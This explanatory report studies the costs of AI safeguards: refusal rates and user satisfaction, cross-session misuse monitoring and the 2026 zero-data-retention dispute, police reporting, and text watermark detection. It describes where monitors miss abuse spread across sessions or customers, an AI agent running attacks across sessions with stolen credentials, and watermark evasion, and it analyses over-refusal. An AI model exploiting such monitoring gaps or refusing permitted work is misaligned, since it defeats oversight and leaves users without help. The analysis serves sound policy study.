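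### Why losing a vote differs from losing a user

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found what looks like a much larger penalty for refusing. Pasch analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%.

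Refusals can lose most head-to-head votes without driving away most users. A voter sees the refusal next to an answer and can choose the answer with no effort. Someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal and has to decide whether finding another model is worth the trouble. A vote also records which reply was better but not by how much, so refusals could lose nearly every vote even if each one were only slightly annoying and nobody left. Votes do help predict which model people would choose if switching were easy, and *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses them to model market shares.

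Votes are more useful for comparing one refusal with another. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. Many of the rest were light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes, compared with 7% for unflagged ones, so people were a little more forgiving when the request was plainly dubious. Longer refusals also did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives, though Pasch didn't vary the length experimentally.

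### Partial answers and the user's intent

Providers that must refuse can still choose how they refuse. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot replies each. The replies were to questions that looked innocent, such as how vaccines work or how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Each question came with an assigned motive, either benign (rescuing a relative's family photos) or malicious (exposing somebody's private conversations). The chatbot either answered fully or held back in one of four ways.

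| Reply | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 |
| Refusal with a suggested alternative | 2.8 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 |

Partial answers lowered user satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did. But the partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was missing. Users who don't know that the model is withholding something can't look for it elsewhere or appeal, much like the researchers whom Fable 5 at first passed to a weaker model without notice. A provider could give the same general information and say that it has left out the details, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that version. They also didn't test whether partial answers protect anyone. An incomplete answer about breaking into a network might still help an intruder, even if a vague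 reply about vaccines is harmless.

The motive participants were assigned had almost no overall effect on their satisfaction. They liked full answers nearly as much when they were playing someone with harmful plans. Satisfaction scores therefore can't be used to judge whether a refusal was right, because the survey doesn't include the people the refusal protects.

Zheng and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their further claim that malicious users react worse to refusals than benign users do. They tried to separate the effects of the motive, the refusal and whether the reply suited the motive, but in their design any two of these determine the third, so the individual coefficients can't be interpreted separately. Adding the coefficients together still recovers the predicted ratings. Predicted satisfaction with a flat refusal was about 0.7 points lower when the motive was benign, and for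 partial answers the motive made no difference. This fits common sense, though participants were playing a part and may not have felt what a real user would.

### When explanations stop helping

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether an explanation still helps when refusals are frequent. They showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers, some right and some wrong. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals among the replies. Some groups saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer, while others also saw a short reason, such as conflicting information.

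When participants received two refusals, giving a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. These refusals came from a lack of knowledge and didn't imply suspicion of the user, so the experiment tested only the effects of wording and frequency. Still, it suggests a problem for safeguards whose false alarms fall on a few professions. A well-written explanation may do little for a biologist who gets refusals all day, even if it works well for someone who gets one a month.

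Participants also preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. A provider that tuned its model only for user satisfaction could therefore reward confident mistakes.

### The reported fall in Gemini's rating

App-store ratings might seem to offer a simpler measure, and a supposed example circulated in September 2026. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an anonymous blog post from The AI Downside, said that Google had tightened the Gemini app's filters in late August without announcing it. According to the post, users complained that the app blocked harmless fiction and a question about document formats, and the app's rating on the Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

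The complaints may well be real, but there is no sound confirmation of the reported fall in the app's rating. The blog took its figures from the app tracker MWM. According to AppGoblin's *Google Gemini*, the Android app had 40.7 million ratings before the update, with an average of 4.57, and was gaining about 646,000 a week. Lowering a simple average of all those ratings to 3.86 would take about 10 million one-star ratings. At that pace, they would take nearly four months to accumulate, but the blog post appeared within two weeks of the update.

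MWM may have averaged only recent reviews. It also reported that Google Drive's rating rose by 0.7 stars after a single update, which would be hard to explain if it had averaged all reviews. AppFollow's *Google Gemini*, which lists an update from 23 September, still showed an average of 4.7 on Apple's US store. ClickYourApp's *Google Gemini* had shown the same average in May.

Even a confirmed fall in the rating would not show that the filters caused it. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll in which over 60% of some 1,200 readers thought Gemini had got worse. The complaints behind the poll were about misunderstandings and poor performance, which could lower a rating without any change to the filters. The episode therefore can't be used to estimate how much a stricter filter harms users or providers.

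### A procedure for measuring the cost

A provider, or a business customer with its own logs, could measure the cost of refusals as follows.

1. Record the date of every change to the model, the filters and the wording of refusals, and analyse each period separately. Outsiders can rerun a fixed set of prompts, as Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, did to detect changes that companies had not announced.
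2. Choose several outcomes. The next message is the easiest to measure, but returning within a month and cancelling matter more to the provider, and time lost matters more to the user.
3. Find a fair comparison. An experiment is best where it is safe, for example one that randomly assigns different wordings of a refusal. To estimate the effect of refusing at all, use near-identical prompts if the model's refusals vary by chance. If a classifier has a fixed cut-off, compare requests that score just above it with requests that score just below.
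4. Calculate margins of error by user, because one person's conversations resemble each other.
5. Have people read a sample of the follow-up messages and separate retries, escalation and complaints from new work. An AI judge is a poor substitute for asking users what they think of a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do.
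6. Convert the results into each party's own losses and report them separately.

Suppose a company's assistant handles 2,000,000 conversations a month and refuses 20,000 of them (1%). The company estimates that a refusal makes users 6 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation, with an interval from 2 to 10. That means 1,200 fewer continued conversations, with a plausible range of 400 to 2,000. The refusals reach 15,000 subscribers and raise their cancellation rate by 0.2 percentage points, so the company loses 30 subscribers. If each would have paid another $200, the company loses $6,000.

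In this invented case, reviewers judge 16,000 of the refusals to be false alarms, and each wastes three minutes of a user's time. Users lose 800 hours, worth $24,000 at $30 an hour. A company that looked only at cancellations would miss this loss to users, which is 80% of the total cost.

Several signs suggest that a measurement of this kind has gone wrong.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| More users carry on after a refusal than after an answer | The analysis counts persistent retries as satisfaction |
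| A few people account for much of the log | The margin of error is too narrow |
| The loss shrinks as the matching gets closer | The prompts differed, and the refusals get the blame |
| The model nearly always refuses a given prompt | There are too few answered conversations for comparison |
| Two labellers disagree about which replies are refusals | Partial answers are ending up in the wrong group |
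| The cost falls while a profession's use of the model also falls | The worst-affected users have already left |

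## Monitoring for misuse: who keeps the records and who bears the cost

Users notice refusals but rarely notice misuse monitoring, because the provider does it in the background, often after the model has answered. But monitoring across sessions requires someone to keep a record of what users wrote and what the model replied. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers disagreed over who should keep that record.

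### Why checking each request misses some abuse

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A systems administrator might ask either question on a normal day, but together they may point to an attack.

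Weak signs of misuse can add up quickly. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and a certain kind of question turns up in attackers' sessions three times as often as in other people's. One such question raises the odds to 3 to 10,000, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. If the question turns up in ten sessions and each is independent evidence, the odds are multiplied by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and the chance that the account is an attacker's rises to about 86%. If the records cover only five of those sessions, the chance is about 2%. Real evidence accumulates more slowly, because a penetration tester may ask all ten questions for the same innocent reason.

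Some abuse is spread across multiple agents and sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a thief who uses a company's access key is also hard to spot, because each request can look like ordinary work. The theft is detectable only as a change from the company's usual pattern of use.

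A system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some record of it, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's Chinese trade report *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Under its earlier zero data retention agreements, Anthropic discarded prompts and answers but kept the results of its safety classifiers. These results expose much less than stored conversations would, but nobody can use them to check whether the classifiers were right.

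Stored text can help honest users too. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists reducing false alarms as one of Anthropic's stated purposes for keeping data. A reviewer who sees a whole project may recognise defensive work that a classifier can't identify from a single request.

### What the records cost

An attacker can steal whatever is on a server, and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in The Batch, reports that after The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased themselves. OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data.

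The provider's staff may also read the records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes the limits the company set in June. Employees could open a conversation only if the customer asked in writing or a flag suggested potential serious harm. A small group of approved reviewers used tools that prevented copying, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. These are serious precautions, but a mistaken flag can still lead a reviewer to read an innocent user's conversation.

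A false alarm can also keep data in storage longer. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal requirements. In one version of its policy, the safety exception covers anything its automated systems have flagged. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the company can keep flagged content for up to two years.

Storing records is cheap, at least for text. The larger expense is reviewers' time, which somebody has to pay for whether the flags are right or wrong.

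Self-censorship is probably the hardest harm of monitoring to measure, because unasked questions leave no record. People who believe a reviewer may read their conversations might not ask about a debt, a pregnancy or a suspicion about their boss. A provider could look for this effect by comparing how often people raise sensitive subjects before and after it changes its rules. It could count topics automatically, without storing any text for the study.

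### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic had been considering a change to its retention policy for some time before it released the models that prompted the change. According to its safety roadmap, the company's leaders received an internal report on 29 March on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

The new rule took effect on 9 June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. In practice, this affected only organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept everyone else's conversations, including those on consumer plans. These organisations could keep their old terms on older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones.

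Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies in regulated industries generally accepted the security argument but had trouble using a model that required data retention. To let another company hold sensitive data, they had to notify their customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many also had to follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security concludes that they objected only to who would do the review.

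Forrester also worried that safety monitoring and government access now looked related, because the 30-day window matched one in a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before release. The objection is weak, because giving officials a model to test doesn't give them customers' prompts.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called data retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also admitted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across related interactions without letting its staff read them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI notes that customers had to let the provider keep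 sensitive content to use some recent models, a fairly clear reference to Anthropic.

Bloomberg reported a day later that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets the customer hold the stored conversations while Anthropic's software scans them. The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention in the meantime.

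That interim offer shifted some risk to third parties. Customers who accepted it had no monitoring of stored conversations across sessions, a safeguard Anthropic had called essential only weeks before. Anthropic's classifiers still checked each request, and it could withdraw the offer in response to misuse. Large, well-known firms are also unlikely to be criminals themselves. But Anthropic's own example of hard-to-detect misuse was the theft of business customers' credentials, and a thief would presumably prefer an account that nobody monitored over time.

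Both systems have since moved beyond preview. Pogorelec reported on 25 November that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, retention for at least 30 days remains the default for every Fable and Mythos model, and the interim offer now covers Fable 5.2.

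OpenAI's developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as a form of zero data retention for approved customers who set up their own storage. The same documentation contains exceptions to the August promise. With written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model. It may then keep the content encrypted on its own infrastructure, where no human reviews it unless the law requires that. Or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than they looked in August, since Anthropic, which started from retention, made room for customers who couldn't accept it, and OpenAI kept the right to suspend the zero retention it started from.

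### How the designs compare

The table follows a stored conversation through each system. Private Safety Processing has two columns because OpenAI offers to scan data in either place.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or in the customer's cloud environment | The customer's cloud account | Infrastructure the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted |
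| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| What signal leaves | Reviewers can open flagged conversations | A report to the customer, without prompts or answers | Category and severity to OpenAI, a full alert to the customer | The same |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides whether to act | The same |
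| Who pays for storage | Not stated | The customer | The customer, who supplies it | Not stated |

Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment.

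OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches differ most in what the provider learns. OpenAI learns that a customer's account has raised, for example, a severe cybersecurity flag, and can suspend the account without seeing the conversation. Gogia describes this as the customer holding the case while the provider holds the alert. Under the approach Anthropic announced, flags go directly to the customer, and the announcement mentions no signal that returns to Anthropic.

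Both arrangements are less private than keeping no records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it", because the provider's software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it. A customer who holds the keys still has to trust that the software does only what the provider says. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit.

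Technology could reduce the need for trust. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware, and remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic evidence of the software a distant machine is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because a customer may have checked last month's monitoring software, but the provider has to change it whenever attackers change their behaviour.

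### What is lost when customers review their own flags

The customer may well be better than a stranger at Anthropic at reviewing some misuse flags. If a classifier flags a penetration tester's work, the tester's employer can check the contract to see whether the work was authorized, which the classifier can't do. If a thief is using the company's credentials, the company is the first victim and has a strong reason to act quickly.

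Sending misuse flags to the customer is a bigger problem when the customer benefits from the misuse or would be embarrassed by it. Suppose an employee uses Claude to break into a competitor's network and a manager is pleased with the results. The flag goes to the company that gains from the break-in, and the competitor never hears of it. A company that didn't welcome the break-in may still close the case quietly to avoid a lawsuit.

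Storing records separately may also hide campaigns that span several companies. A group that uses stolen keys from six firms might leave little evidence in each firm's records, but someone who sees all six sets can connect it. OpenAI could at least notice that six customers had raised the same category of flag in one week. Anthropic says it monitors across sessions and accounts, but its announcement doesn't specify whether it also monitors across customers.

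Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use the stored information to train models or classifiers. A bank would want this, but it deprives Anthropic of examples that could have reduced false alarms for everyone else.

Employees may have less privacy once their employer, rather than Anthropic, holds the records. Anthropic sent flagged conversations to a stranger bound by strict rules, but an employer sets its own access policy, and the reader could be someone from the same office. An employee asking about harassment by a manager might prefer that a stranger read the conversation.

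These invented figures show how costs might change for a bank with 20,000 staff. The bank keeps 30 days of conversations, about 3 terabytes, at $25 per terabyte a month, or $900 a year. The monitoring raises 40 flags a week, and each takes 45 minutes to investigate. That is 30 hours a week, or about $125,000 a year at $80 an hour. If two of the 40 flags are genuine, the bank spends 15 hours and $1,200 on each real case. Anthropic's decision not to charge for the system is therefore worth less than it appears, because most of the cost is the work the bank's own staff now do. Gogia says of OpenAI's version that zero data retention relocates the burden of investigation rather than removing it.

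A regulator, or a provider that wants to protect third parties, can leave all review to the customer, which gives the most privacy. It can instead require the customer to report how it resolved severe flags, without sharing the underlying text, and let the provider suspend access if the customer doesn't answer. Or it can send severe flags to an independent reviewer who has the right clearances and no stake in the outcome, but this costs more and lets another person see the data. The second option looks best for most businesses, since it preserves most of the privacy and makes flags harder to ignore. The third makes more sense for weapons and large intrusions, where one concealed case could do enormous harm.

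This kind of review can get worse without anyone noticing. If a customer dismisses nearly every flag within a minute or two, its staff probably aren't investigating. A customer that never finds misuse among senior staff may not be checking them. The provider can test reviewers by planting simulated cases, with the customer's agreement, and counting how many they catch. The length of the monitoring window also matters. In the calculation above, halving the number of recorded sessions turned a strong suspicion into almost none. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long its rolling window runs and hasn't argued that 30 days is necessary.

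### What individual users would pay to keep people out

The new terms are for businesses, and OpenAI's system doesn't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro users. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important and a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security notes that this feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. Even businesses need approval, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

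There is a good reason to treat individuals differently from banks, because if individuals reviewed their own flags, attackers would be reviewing theirs. That justifies having somebody else review the flags, but it doesn't explain why an individual's conversations need to be open to the provider's staff when a bank's don't. OpenAI's second design, in which the provider holds encrypted records and receives only a category and a severity, could in principle protect individuals too. The banks got better terms partly because they could refuse to buy, which gave them influence that one person cancelling a subscription doesn't have.

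Individuals seem to care who reads their conversations. A June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, weighted to represent all such users, measured how much they valued different ways of handling their data. They would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep humans out of their conversations. They would pay less to keep their conversations from models. The amounts were higher for more sensitive tasks.

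The figure comes from a choice experiment. In an experiment of this kind, people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in several features and in price. Nobody has to name a figure for privacy. The researchers work it out from how much extra people will accept in price to get the feature:

$$\text{willingness to pay} = -\frac{\beta_{\text{feature}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

Here $\beta_{\text{feature}}$ measures how much a feature adds to an option's appeal, and $\beta_{\text{price}}$, normally negative, measures how much each extra dollar a month changes that appeal. If a ban on human review added 0.56 and each extra dollar subtracted 0.05, the result would be 0.56 / 0.05, or $11.20 a month.

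This method is better than asking people whether privacy matters to them, since nearly everyone says yes. A well-known weakness is that nobody has to pay, and people tend to be more generous with imaginary money. A list of features also draws their attention to data handling that they might ignore when subscribing. The same survey found that almost everyone was concerned about privacy, but whether they acted on it depended on what they knew. A more convincing test would offer a random group of subscribers a plan without human review and measure how many buy it at $5, $10 and $15.

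Even if the $11.20 figure is accurate, it measures only the value to the user, not to the potential victim of an attack that a human reviewer might have caught. It is a privacy cost to users, and someone still has to compare it with whatever protection human review provides. If users mind human readers more than automated ones, a provider can reduce the burden on them considerably by making human review rarer, even if it stores just as much text.

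### When to report a user to the police

Human review matters most when a conversation suggests that someone may get hurt. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence, and the company banned the account. OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the account didn't meet its threshold for doing so, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and later said it would have referred the account under its revised criteria.

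The case is a strong argument that providers should do more than ban a dangerous user, because a ban protects the provider's service but does little for the people the user may be planning to hurt. It is weaker evidence that a report to police would have prevented the killings. Police already knew the attacker from earlier mental health calls to the home, so a report might have prompted a decisive visit or might only have been filed.

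One known failure also can't show how many innocent people would be reported under a looser threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and 20 of them belong to people who will attack someone. A strict threshold leads to 100 reports, including four of the 20. A looser one leads to 2,000 reports, including 14 of the 20. The change adds reports of ten future attackers and 1,890 harmless people, or 189 harmless people for each additional attacker. If one in five reports of future attackers prevents an attack, the change prevents two attacks, with 945 harmless people reported for each.

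Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what happens after a report. If an officer checks the name against existing records and usually does nothing more, 945 checks seem justified to prevent a killing. Armed visits to 945 homes would be dangerous in themselves. A looser threshold might also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including some who would otherwise have accepted an offer of help.

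OpenAI says the law already requires it, like other frontier providers, to report apparent images of child sexual abuse. It keeps flagged images for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention. A duty to report is easier to justify for these images than for violent conversations, because the image itself may be evidence of a crime and a trained reviewer can look at it. Reviewing a violent conversation means predicting what somebody will do, and the user may be writing a novel.

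A duty to report threats should therefore not cover every violent conversation. It could apply when a human reviewer finds a specific target, a plan, or signs of preparation such as getting a weapon, even if the attack isn't imminent. A company sees only part of a person's life, so it is poorly placed to judge whether an attack is imminent, and in the Canadian case the attack came eight months after the ban. The provider should also record the cases it decides not to report and have an outsider review a sample of them, because otherwise it will discover its mistakes only after an attack has been in the news.

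Designs that keep humans from reviewing conversations make a reporting duty harder to carry out. A provider that receives only the label "violence, severe" can't tell whether the user was planning violence or writing a novel, so it must either report based on the label alone or leave the decision to the customer. OpenAI's documentation already makes customers with zero data retention responsible for any reporting the law requires of them. A bank with a legal department can manage this, but a small company that has built a companion app on someone else's model may have nobody who knows the duty exists.

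## Watermarks: a benefit to readers and a cost to users

Unlike misuse monitoring, a watermark doesn't require anyone to store the conversation, because the evidence is in the text itself. The user doesn't notice the watermark while writing. The drawbacks appear later, when someone runs a detector on the text and interprets the result. Some affect people who have never used an AI model.

### What a detector counts

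A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several good candidates for the next one. A simple watermark uses a secret key and the last few words to split the vocabulary into favoured and ordinary tokens, with a new split at every step. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose favoured tokens. Readers can't see this, but anyone with the key can reconstruct each split and count the favoured tokens.

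People who write without the model hit favoured tokens only by chance. The detector measures how far a text departs from chance:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1 - \gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $g$ is the number of favoured tokens, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the vocabulary that the key favours. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens over what chance would give, and the denominator is the usual size of chance variation.

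In a 200-token text with $\gamma = 0.5$, chance would give an average of 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector finds 130, then $z = 30 / 7.07$, or about 4.24. By the normal approximation, about 110 of every 10 million human texts would score at least that high, while an exact calculation gives about 130. Both figures assume that tokens are independent. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that repeated content and correlated samples can make errors more common.

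If the watermark raises the favoured share to 65%, a threshold this strict would catch only about half of marked 200-token texts, though it would catch 97% of 400-token ones. Lowering the threshold to 117 favoured tokens would catch 98% of the shorter texts, but it would also flag about 100,000 of the 10 million human-written texts.

People whose own writing is wrongly flagged bear the harm from that error. They may lose a grade or a contract, or spend a week defending themselves, and it is hard to prove that they didn't use an AI tool. The provider loses nothing, and neither does anyone who did use the model. A safeguard meant to protect third parties therefore leaves a small group of them worse off.

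A watermark detector's flags are less reliable when marked text is rare, just as a request-blocking classifier's flags are less reliable when the requests it targets are rare. Phan and colleagues give the example of a million documents, of which 0.1% are watermarked. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. Someone checking a text may also have to run several detectors, because each provider has its own key. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, about 18% of human texts would be flagged by at least one.

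Few people who receive such a result will do this arithmetic. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) imagine a professor who hears that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. A court could call experts to contest the figure, but a university department usually has no comparable procedure.

### When a correct result does harm

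A watermark detector can also harm someone when its result is correct. Many people who write in a second language use a chatbot to improve their English, and a detector may correctly find the chatbot's watermark in work whose ideas are entirely their own. The better-known problem is with detectors that judge style, which may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. A watermark detector looks for a key rather than a style, so it should be less prone to that bias, though Susser and colleagues would still want studies to check.

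*ChainMark* (2026), a proposal for a new text watermark, lists harms the watermark might cause. Non-native writers, students under unfair AI policies, and whistleblowers who use a model to reword sensitive material would suffer more than other users. A whistleblower may have good reason to hide their writing style, and a watermark could make the reworded document easier to dismiss.

How strongly a text is watermarked depends on the kind of help Claude gives. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark only affects words Claude chooses, and that light proofreading may leave too few of them for the mark to be detected. In a translation, Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI text, a worry that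 is mostly unfounded for tidying but not for translation. A Spanish researcher who has Claude translate a paper she drafted in Spanish gets a full watermark, while an English colleague who asks Claude to fix the commas gets almost none.

A positive result can't distinguish these cases from a paper that Claude wrote from nothing. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's paper on its text watermark, said in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) that OpenAI's method has the same limit. Li called the mark a clue for tracing a text's origin and said it can't establish how much of the text a human wrote. A school or employer that punishes people based on a mark alone is therefore treating it as proof of something it can't establish.

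### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

At the end of 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer science professor working on a safety project at OpenAI, said that the company planned to present its text watermark in more detail within months, but it didn't. By August 2024, according to The Decoder (2024), the tool had been ready for about a year, but OpenAI still hadn't released it. In April 2023 the company commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In its survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69% believed the technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. The Wall Street Journal published the figures in August 2024, and Willison (2024) quotes them in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*.

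The answers differ roughly as you would expect, since the public would get most of the protection and ChatGPT's users would bear most of the burden. The 30% is weak evidence of how many people would have left, because people can say they will use a product less without doing so. The question also specified a rival without watermarks, so the answers don't show how users would react if every provider had them. Willison concluded that with several good models on the market, watermarking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

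OpenAI gave other reasons. According to The Decoder, it confirmed that the detector existed and said that it could unfairly affect non-native English speakers, and that even a low rate of false alarms would produce many errors across a large volume of text. It also said that people could get around the detector. Every text watermark has this weakness, so watermarks mostly identify people who weren't trying to hide anything. The company said it was looking into signed metadata instead, which could eliminate false alarms.

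These are good reasons, but they were also convenient for a company that feared losing customers. OpenAI acknowledged similar weaknesses when it introduced a text watermark in October 2026 to comply with European law, so the change was probably due more to the law than to any technical advance.

### What watermarks do to quality

Users would have another good reason to object if watermarks made the writing worse. Google's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, avoids most of this problem by running a tournament for each token. The model draws candidates using its ordinary probabilities, so likely words turn up more often. A secret function, seeded by the key and the previous four tokens, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates are paired, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in further rounds with new secret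 scores until one token is left. To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them, since marked text will have more high scores than expected by chance.

A word the model would never have used can't win, because it never enters the tournament. With two competitors in each match, the method also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average across random seeds. Li illustrates this kind of balance with a sentence about the weather in which "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. Half of the possible keys might give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half a 30% chance, so its average chance across all keys is still 50%.

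Google tested SynthID-Text on live users by watermarking some of Gemini's responses and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is strong evidence that the average user loses very little, but weaker evidence about unusual uses, because most people never rate an answer. The version that Dathathri and colleagues tested also somewhat reduces variety among responses, which might bother someone who repeats the same request 20 times to get 20 ideas for a slogan.

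Other methods have a larger downside for users. Text watermarked with *ChainMark* has a perplexity of 3.66, roughly double the 1.80 to 1.93 of the alternatives. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each word. As *ChainMark*'s impact statement acknowledges, this increase affects every user, including the great majority who would never try to deceive anyone.

SynthID has since spread beyond Google. Google uses the text version in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a variant for Claude. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID marks for the company's images in May, and OpenAI added them to audio in July. For text, OpenAI built its own method, textGrain, which sets an explicit limit on how much of the model's random choice the mark may use.

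### Why Google gains more from marking than a chatbot company

A company that only sells access to a chatbot gets little from marking its output beyond a better reputation. Google also runs a search engine and YouTube, and Meta runs social networks, so they have to sort through what everybody's models produce. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig identify two motives for such companies in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). Models can get worse when trained on AI-generated material, so developers benefit from being able to recognise it. Social media companies may also be liable under European law for distributing harmful content, and marks help them find it.

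Suppose, with invented figures, that watermarking drives away customers worth $10 million a year at each of two companies. One sells only a chatbot. The other also runs a video site, where it spends $200 million a year on finding fakes, and watermarks cut that spending by 8%, or $16 million. The chatbot company loses $10 million a year, while the video company gains $6 million. Part of the video company's saving comes from watermarks the chatbot company paid for, so the video company has a good reason to want rivals to use watermarks it can read.

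Most companies with AI image generators didn't mark their images adequately when no law required it. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used generators in 2025 and found adequate machine-readable marks in 19 of them (38%). Only 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. Technical difficulty can't explain much of this, because the tools for marking images were already well developed.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) offers a better explanation. A company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not anyone can verify that it works. A really good watermark costs more. If the company publishes its detector, people can use it to evade or forge the mark, and if it keeps the detector private, it has to manage keys and access. The first company to add a watermark may lose users to a rival without one, and political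 changes may make the investment pointless. Nemecek and colleagues want technical standards, independent audits and penalties, because a company that only has to say it has a watermark has little reason to build a good one.

### What European law requires

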